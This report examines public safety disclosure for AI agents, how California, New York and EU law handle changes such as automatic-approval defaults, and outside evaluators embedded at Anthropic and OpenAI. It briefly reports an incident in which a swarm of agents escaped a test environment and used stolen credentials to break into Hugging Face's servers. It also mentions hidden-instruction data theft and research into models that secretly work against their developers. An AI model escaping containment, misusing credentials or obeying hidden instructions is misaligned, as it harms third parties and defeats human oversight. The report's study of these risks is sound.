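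*Building Browser Agents*, a paper from November 2025, argues that better detection won't be enough, because detectors lower the chance of a successful attack without eliminating any type of attack, and even very small failure rates are unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. That standard for failure rates is too strict as a general rule, because people fall for fraudulent emails too and still run their own bank accounts. But one successful method can work against many copies of the same agent at once, so there is a good case for limiting what each copy can access.

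In August 2026, Anthropic gave Cowork its own browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, this browser doesn't share the user's tabs or logins. A hidden instruction on a web page therefore can't make Claude use the accounts open in the user's everyday browser. Constantin's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026) reports that the built-in browser is on by default. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork is coming to your Chrome browser* reports that Anthropic also brought Cowork to Chrome's side panel that month. There, Claude uses the user's existing logins, and automatic approval is the default.

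## What the makers of thirty agents disclose about testing

Comet's customers learned of its security audit ten months after the auditors did the work. Other agents may have similar gaps in their public record. The broadest check is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. They found plenty of public information about what 30 widely used agents can do, but little about how anyone had tested them.

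### Choosing and describing the agents

The team asked AI research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to name significant agents, and people then screened the 95 candidates. An agent had to work with little oversight and meet at least one test of importance: 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, a developer worth $1 billion or more, or a developer that belonged to certain safety or transparency initiatives. It also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. The last rule excluded GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool but allowed Claude Code, which people also use for other work.

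The 30 agents come from only 22 companies. OpenAI makes five of the agents and Google makes three, so the totals partly reflect the habits of a few large developers.

Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each author handled the same fields for all thirty agents. A second person reviewed each answer, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations and ran no tests of their own. "None found" means the team found no public information, while "None" means it had confirmed that something was absent.

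The entries describe the agents as of 31 December 2025. The companies had from 12 December to 11 January, over the holidays, to correct them. Only 23% replied, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. A company that didn't reply may have found its entry correct or may never have read the email, so this check is limited evidence that the entries are accurate.

### What they found

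Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal results, outside testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. Across the thirty agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries were empty (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 other entries (about 8%).

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a way to report flaws | 18 |
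| A company safety framework | 15 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| An agent-specific system card | 4 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |

The 135 empty fields include some that should perhaps be empty, because an agent with no reported incident has a blank incident field, which counts as a gap. This is apparently why ChatGPT agent, which has information in the other seven fields, doesn't have a complete record, while Claude Code does. Manus has only one filled safety field and is one of eight agents with a reported incident or security concern, so its one disclosure seems to be a problem that someone else found. If the incident field is blank for the other 22 agents, leaving it out would lower the empty share only slightly, to about 54%.

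The number of system cards is less certain. Staufer and colleagues count four agents with agent-specific cards: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere they write that only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a "dedicated" one. The individual entries help explain the difference. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* relies on a section about agentic misuse in the card for the model Opus 4.5, and AI Agent Index's *Codex* cites an addendum to a system card.

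Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a model that Google trained to operate a computer, not one of the 30 agents. The *Gemini* entry in the AI Agent Index cites it for its guardrails, but the safety results in that entry come from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a strict count, ChatGPT agent is therefore the only one of the 30 with its own card.

The team found no information on outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents and documented it for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. The remaining four are probably those with weaker or less relevant evidence. The Claude Code entry lists a Gray Swan benchmark that appears in the Opus 4.5 card. Google mentions "external raters" for Gemini without naming them. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

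The fourth is ChatGPT agent, for which AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists testing by SecureBio. Leaving this agent out of the documented cases while including ChatGPT is odd, because the outside tests in AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* were all of the GPT-5 model. The team instructed annotators in its guide not to count tests of a model alone unless the developer properly related them to the agent. The three documented cases therefore don't match the set of agents that outsiders tested.

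### Chat, browser and business agents

Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy by what is left for the user to do. At level 1 the user directs the work, at level 3 the agent consults the user, at level 4 the user only approves, and at level 5 the user can only watch.

| Type | Agents | Usual autonomy level | Empty safety fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1–3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 4–5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
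| Business | 13 | 1–2 during design, 3–5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The agents that work with the least supervision therefore tend to have the least public safety information. This may be partly because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which publish the most about safety in general, make seven of the 12 chat agents.

The type of product also seems to matter. Google's consumer chatbot has an entry full of model evaluations, while the AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* entry lists "None found" for the risks evaluated, internal results, outside testing and benchmarks. It does list guardrails, a bug bounty and a flaw, reported to Google in June 2025, that could have let hidden instructions steal data without the user clicking anything.

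Makers of business agents more often publish certificates for standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern how a company manages security and protects data. These certificates help a customer decide whether to trust a supplier with its records, but they don't measure how often an agent follows a malicious instruction in an email. Many business platforms leave customers to protect themselves against such instructions. Salesforce and Zapier, for example, generally offer guardrails as optional modules. Seven of the 13 business agents had documented options for guardrails but no documented sandbox.

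The paper's list of documented security incidents only weakly supports its claim that they "concentrate in browser agents". The list includes two of the five browser agents, three of the 12 chat agents and three of the 13 business agents. If it had included one fewer browser agent, the difference would have disappeared.

### American and Chinese developers

US companies make 21 of the 30 agents and Chinese companies make five. One of the five Chinese agents, Z.ai's AutoGLM, had a published safety framework, compared with 14 of the other 25. One of the five had documented compliance standards. US companies make all three agents with documented outside testing.

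To avoid missing Chinese sources, the team consulted two experts on the Chinese industry, and two native speakers checked the coverage of safety frameworks in Mandarin. The team still warns that Chinese companies may follow standards without documenting it publicly. Some have also published research papers on agents that operate computers, but the count of system cards doesn't include those papers.

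There are only five Chinese products, and one more framework would double their total. A framework sets out how a company intends to manage risk. A company can publish one without testing a particular agent, or test an agent carefully without publishing one. The figures are therefore good evidence that outsiders can read less about Chinese agents, but they don't reliably show which country's agents are safer.

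### Why a test of the model may not cover the agent

Almost all the agents made outside the big AI companies and China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the developers of those models do test them. Staufer and colleagues argue that those test results may not carry over to agents built on the models, because control over a finished agent is often split among several companies.

In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, OpenAI supplies the model, while HubSpot supplies the harness and some of the tools. The customer fills in a template, decides what the agent should do and chooses what triggers it, such as a change in a database. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

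OpenAI can test whether its model resists prompt injections in general, but it doesn't know which records this agent can change. HubSpot knows its own tools but can't foresee every way a customer will use them, and the customer, who does know that, can't inspect the model. The agent could therefore email the wrong price list to 5,000 people even if OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer had each done their own tests properly.

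Testing every possible agent isn't realistic. Suppose a platform offers three models, ten tools that customers can switch on or off, and a choice about whether to require approval. Customers could then build 3 × 2¹⁰ × 2 = 6,144 different agents. The platform could still test the most common combinations, especially those that act without approval, and publish the results.

OpenAI has an easier job testing ChatGPT agent because it controls the model and the harness and can see how people use the product, but it doesn't control the websites the agent visits. Perplexity can see where Comet runs, but Comet also relies on outside websites and tools.

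Model tests are still useful. Staufer and colleagues accept that reliance on a few models could simplify evaluation, since testers can concentrate on those. If one of those models gets better at resisting hidden instructions, many agents improve at once. But Bai, Duan and colleagues found that the harness matters too, so a buyer who sees only the model's score could be badly misled.

A developer can cover both the model and the product in one document. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers a coding model for Codex, describes the model's training against prompt injections and the product's protections, such as its sandbox. The addendum came out four months before Auto-review, so it couldn't cover that feature.

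### Missing disclosure and missing testing

Some summaries of the study go further than its data, in which an entry of "None found" does not show whether undisclosed testing took place. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from the University of Cambridge, says developers are "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which suggests that the evidence exists. The home page of the AI Agent Index shortens "no third-party testing information" to "no third-party testing", which implies that no such testing happened.

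Comet's entry is the clearest example of why this matters, because it couldn't include the audit, which was still unpublished. The ChatGPT agent entry lists only SecureBio as an outside tester, although OpenAI had described work by the American and British government institutes in September 2025, well before the cut-off.

The bug bounty count has a similar problem. The entry for ChatGPT agent lists OpenAI's general bounty programme, but the entry for Codex is marked "None found". The count of 18 could be too low if a company-wide programme should count for each product.

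A full entry doesn't prove that testing was good, either. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, but most of its evaluation evidence concerns the model Opus 4.5. Some of the guardrails listed, such as blocking risky websites and confirming purchases, look more like those of Anthropic's browser extension. A reader could not have learned from any of this how often an automatic approval system would miss a dangerous command.

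Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their results support the first conclusion, because a buyer of most of these agents can't find out what anyone tested. The results can't show how much harm this lack of disclosure causes, or whether companies that publish more have safer products.

### Other surveys and what has changed

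No newer edition of the Index appears to have come out by early December 2026. The authors revised the paper in May, and it has since passed peer review for a conference, but the data still describe the end of 2025. For example, Claude Code's entry describes permission prompts for commands and file edits, although auto mode is now the default.

The previous edition isn't a good baseline for measuring progress, because the newer edition favours big companies and excludes many academic projects, and only nine of its 45 fields are unchanged. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) covered 67 agents, of which 19.4% had a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. In the newer edition, half of the agents have a safety framework. Staufer said in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) that agents had become much more autonomous, "but we don't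 see more information on the safety of these systems."

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have published miss rates for their automatic approval systems. The Index found little evidence of this kind about harnesses. Companies differ in how much they disclose, even about similar tests. In February 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic published how attack success rose with repeated attempts and changed when safeguards were on.

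Surveys of models, rather than agents, suggest that disclosure is poor there too. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies averaged 40 out of 100 on its transparency index, down from the year before. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), a much higher response rate than the 23% for agents. Anthropic was not among the seven, even though Claude Code had the fullest safety documentation in the agent survey, so a company can publish safety documents without responding to researchers.

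A newer approach, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), grades the strength of the evidence. It rated 30 open-source agents on 40 capabilities, such as whether a run must eventually stop and whether consequential actions need control. An agent can earn up to seven "stripes", but more than two requires evidence from actual runs. The team looked only at code and documents, so no agent could earn more than two. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The AI judges hadn't seen enough files to decide on the other 12.

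The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents. The method also isn't reliable enough yet to judge them, since only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same when the team changed which evidence the judges saw. But the Agent Index would be better if it separated safeguards that are documented from those that someone has seen working, because a sentence in a help page can currently fill a field. Naik and colleagues also searched 103 agent benchmarks for relevant keywords and found only eight that dealt with authorisation and 11 with consequential actions, so a company that wanted to test its approval system would have few ready-made tests to choose from.

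Records of harm after release can't yet fill the gap. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, describes a review of 13 model providers that found the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public reports of agent failures but warns against using them to rank vendors, because nobody knows how much people used each product. An agent with ten reported incidents could be dangerous or just widely used.

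The Agent Index also doesn't record when a test took place or whether the tester could delay the release. For models, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records how long outsiders had access before release and what they could use. For GPT-5, the longest continuous access was between two and three weeks, and at least one tester could use a version without the usual safety filters. No comparable record for the 30 agents appears to be public.

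## What the law requires before an agent feature is released

Staufer and colleagues concluded that voluntary reporting is insufficient. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires some reporting, but the pre-release duties mostly apply to new or changed models, so a vendor that removes the permission prompts without changing the model will often have nothing to file.

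Such laws suit a product like ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released with a new model, but they are a poor fit for auto mode because it ran on models customers already had.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties.

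A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The company can publish it at the moment of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

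The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so large developers set their own criteria and must then comply with them. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a change to a model is big enough to need a report. If a developer wrote that turning off human approval by default counts as a substantial modification, it would be legally bound by that definition.

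SB 53 doesn't mention harnesses or permission rules. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model committing a cyberattack or theft with "no meaningful human oversight", but only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose an automatic check lets one bad command through on each of 200,000 computers, and each owner loses $10,000, for a total of $2 billion. This might count as a single incident if one hidden instruction caused all the losses, but not if they came from 200,000 unrelated mistakes.

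The law may come closer to covering a harness feature while only the company's staff can use it. Every three months by default, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Their frameworks must also cover the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use. Anthropic's staff used auto mode for at least seven weeks before customers did, so a summary could in principle have mentioned it. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

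California's SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a release. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out the annual outside audits and shutdown capability required by an earlier bill, SB 1047.

California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list doesn't include "deploy" or "substantially modified", the two terms that matter most for an agent feature.

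### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The trigger in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same wording as California's, but New York requires each framework to describe the company's practices "in detail".

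The main differences are in enforcement. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules to implement the law. Fines start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This is the closest either state comes to setting a condition for release, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what the product can do.

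According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Act does not cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models. HubSpot therefore appears to be exempt for agents that run on OpenAI's model, even though it controls the harness and the approval settings. The OpenClaw foundation is probably exempt too. For such products, the law covers only the model developer, which is the company least involved in deciding whether to remove an approval prompt.

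### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates models separately from the systems built on them. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act scheduled the European Commission's enforcement powers to begin a year later. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

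The Act's definition of "substantial modification" applies to AI systems and matters mainly for those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A general coding agent would not normally be one of these.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, applies much more directly to agent features. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The safety chapter lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk. A signatory must update its report on a model when a material change undermines the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The chapter's examples include new tools and changes in how products use the model. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

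The Cyber Resilience Act, another European law, may eventually fit agent features better. It covers software products, including their updates, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. An update that raises a product's cybersecurity risk can count as a substantial modification under the Act even if the model has not changed.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, for general-purpose models |
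| What triggers a report | A new or substantially modified model | The same | A new model; under the Code, also a material change in tools or use |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Power over a release | No approval step | No approval step, but the company must register | No approval step, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

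### One change of default under all three

Suppose a large developer makes automatic approval the default in a coding agent with a million users, without retraining the model. The conclusions here are interpretations of the legal texts, not a regulator's rulings.

Under California's SB 53, the company appears to owe no new transparency report unless its own framework changes that. The duty applies only to a new or substantially modified model. The law measures a model by its training, including later fine-tuning, and a new permission rule adds no training. The law's definition of deploying does include making a model available to others for "combination with other software", such as a harness, but customers already had that combination.

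Oddly, the company would therefore at least have to consider whether it had made a substantial modification if it retrained its model to be more careful about deleting files, but not if it removed the prompt that asks a person about the deletion.

The answer in New York should be the same from January 2027. The Department of Financial Services could perhaps use its rulemaking power to define "substantially modified", but it would have more trouble applying the term to a model that hasn't changed.

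In the EU, a company that signed the Code would have to consider whether the change undermines its earlier safety case. It arguably does, because the Code treats human oversight as relevant and the new default removes it for most users at once. But the Code is about systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control, not a deleted customer database, so the company could reasonably conclude that its assessment still holds and release the feature the same day. The AI Office might disagree, but probably only after the release.

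None of the three would clearly require a company to disclose the figures most useful to a customer, the check's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Anthropic published a miss rate when it changed its default in August 2026, but none of these texts appears to have required it to.

### Federal review in the United States

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the June 2026 White House executive order behind the voluntary 30-day review, is also about models. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Companies can give the government access to those models before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or preclearance.

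The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors. Unlike the firms that vendors hire, these centres wouldn't depend on money from the developers they assess. The proposal would improve the review of models but wouldn't extend it to harnesses.

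Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review will also leave out open models. The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government can also stop a model through export controls. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access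 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls this pattern a "soft compliance" system, voluntary in name but hard for a company to refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

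These episodes show that the US government can delay a release without a licensing law. But export controls are a crude way to regulate an agent feature. The June directive removed two models from every product that used them, whether or not a person approved each action, and did not address automatic approval on Anthropic's other models.

A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A House draft from June would set state laws aside for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If either became law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could lose force before anyone had tested what "substantially modified" means. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that federal agencies may challenge both state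 laws under an earlier executive order.

The companies disagree about what should replace the present arrangement. 高 reports that Anthropic supports mandatory testing and would let the government block the deployment of high-risk models. OpenAI wants a single federal standard in place of differing state laws. Google has proposed an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the government, to verify voluntary safety audits. All three positions concern models, so even the blocking power that Anthropic supports might not have covered its own change to auto mode.

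### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute tests systems by agreement with their developers. It can find a flaw, as it did in ChatGPT agent, but the government set it up without statutory powers, so it can't order a company to delay release until the flaw is fixed.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must file details of its algorithm with the authorities. They can suspend a service that seriously breaks the rules. The rules don't mention agents, though they would probably cover a public chatbot with agent features. They were written mainly for generated content, and a new approval setting doesn't change what the service may publish. China's measures against OpenClaw on government computers addressed what the agent could do, but they applied to the organisations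 using it and came after its release.

### Guidance that isn't binding

Official guidance addresses autonomy more directly than the laws do. In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA published a governance framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy from the start, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test the agent before deployment. A company following this advice would have to revisit its decision about approvals if it removed an approval step, whatever model it used. But the framework is voluntary, and much of it is written for the organisation deploying the agent, which may not control the vendor's default settings.

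In February 2026, the US Commerce Department's institute began an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering subjects including security and agent identity. These standards could give testers a common method, but they would become a condition for release only if a law, a contract or a large customer required them.

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They include human oversight, "validated deployment" and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Trajectory Labs.

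The companion report covers validated deployment in its part on testing and release. The state laws don't tie release criteria to how much an agent does unsupervised. If a company did so, it would need new evidence to change how much the agent does unsupervised by default, even with the same model. Bengio and colleagues write that governance for agents is only beginning to emerge and that some practices are much better established than others. They also write that developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects share the responsibility. In OpenClaw's case, this left nobody responsible for testing the combination a user runs.

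### Whether a feature should trigger a review

The argument for reviewing features is that risk can change even when the model doesn't. Tests by Bai and colleagues and by Trajectory Labs showed that a single model can obey hidden instructions several times as often in one harness or permission mode as in another. A law that covers only the model would treat these versions as identical. Changing a default can also expose more people than releasing a new model, because customers often choose whether to try a new model.

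The practical objection to requiring a review before each release is that releases come too quickly. Claude Code went from version 2.1.205 on 17 July 2026 to version 2.1.283 on 28 September. That is 78 version numbers in 73 days, though Anthropic may not have released every one. If each had needed a 30-day review, about 32 would have been waiting at any time.

Such a queue would also delay repairs. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT agent in one day, but a mandatory 30-day wait would have left its customers exposed for a month. A law could exempt security fixes, but an update that fixes one problem may also weaken a safeguard, and the vendor would decide whether to call it a security fix.

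A law could avoid much of this by covering only changes that remove a person's approval by default for a large number of users. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic made roughly five such changes: the first change to the default, its extension to all plans, the change for scripted runs, the extension to other Claude apps, and the automatic activation of mods written by Claude. A regulator could feasibly review five changes in three months. The vendor could file its miss and false-alarm rates a few weeks before each change, and the regulator would need the power to delay a change only if that evidence was missing or poor.

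This definition would still miss some features that weaken oversight. Remote control and Claude Code's shortened file display didn't remove any approval steps, but both made it easier to supervise an agent less closely. A broader definition would cover them, but it would also cover many harmless interface changes.

The harder objection is that these features begin as workarounds that users can adopt without asking anyone, such as running a one-line loop or turning on bypass mode. A release rule for vendors doesn't cover a script that people copy from a blog, so delaying the official version may keep some users on a more dangerous workaround. Many Claude Code users were still in bypass mode in August, and auto mode would have been safer for most of them. This is a good reason to let vendors offer such a feature quickly to people who ask for it, but a much weaker reason to skip review before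 making it everyone's default, because most of the people a default reaches weren't using the workaround.

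## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No law requires AI companies to let outsiders watch them build and use their models, but Anthropic and OpenAI both began to allow this in the second half of 2026. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

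Outsiders had mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company's own staff may use a model long before customers do. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Its main example is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Apollo Research had an interest in the argument because it hoped to do this kind of work itself, but the example supports the argument.

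### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require the team to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

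OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside neural networks).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company-wide risks, including how much AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
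| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | The same, and OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
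| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

OpenAI's pilot gives outside assessors less than the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but also concluded that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

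Transluce published the terms of its access to OpenAI's models in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each person Transluce sends. In return, Transluce can tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

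The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit on review before release, because Transluce could not warn the public if it found a dangerous fault in an unreleased model. It could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings and can delay a major model release. None of the known terms at either company lets an evaluator delay a release directly.

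Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger job, in which six people worked at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR took no money from Anthropic for its first assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing, devices and desk space. Anthropic does pay Accenture, and said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend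 at least $1 billion over five years on developing this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but a budget of that size still gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thought it looked like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

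### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the METR team to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. Both groups sit among the staff, read confidential records and can ask people about what they find. But examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change a dangerous practice, and the law requires the bank to hand over its records. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only advise and publish.

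Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

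Gyges is right about authority, but METR's record shows more independence than its office arrangements suggest. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published these criticisms while it still needed Anthropic's cooperation for future reviews. It also has other funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

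METR can also tell the public that it disagrees with the company, whereas bank examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. METR's influence depends almost entirely on this ability to disagree publicly, and therefore on how much of its evidence readers can see.

### METR's first reports

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before the company announced the arrangement. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

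On 5 November, METR published its main estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Using data from all developers instead of Anthropic's models alone lowers one of its estimates from 1.9 to 1.4.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can check little of it. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers mostly have to trust METR's judgment in reaching them.

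Access let METR see information that the public couldn't. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same risk report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

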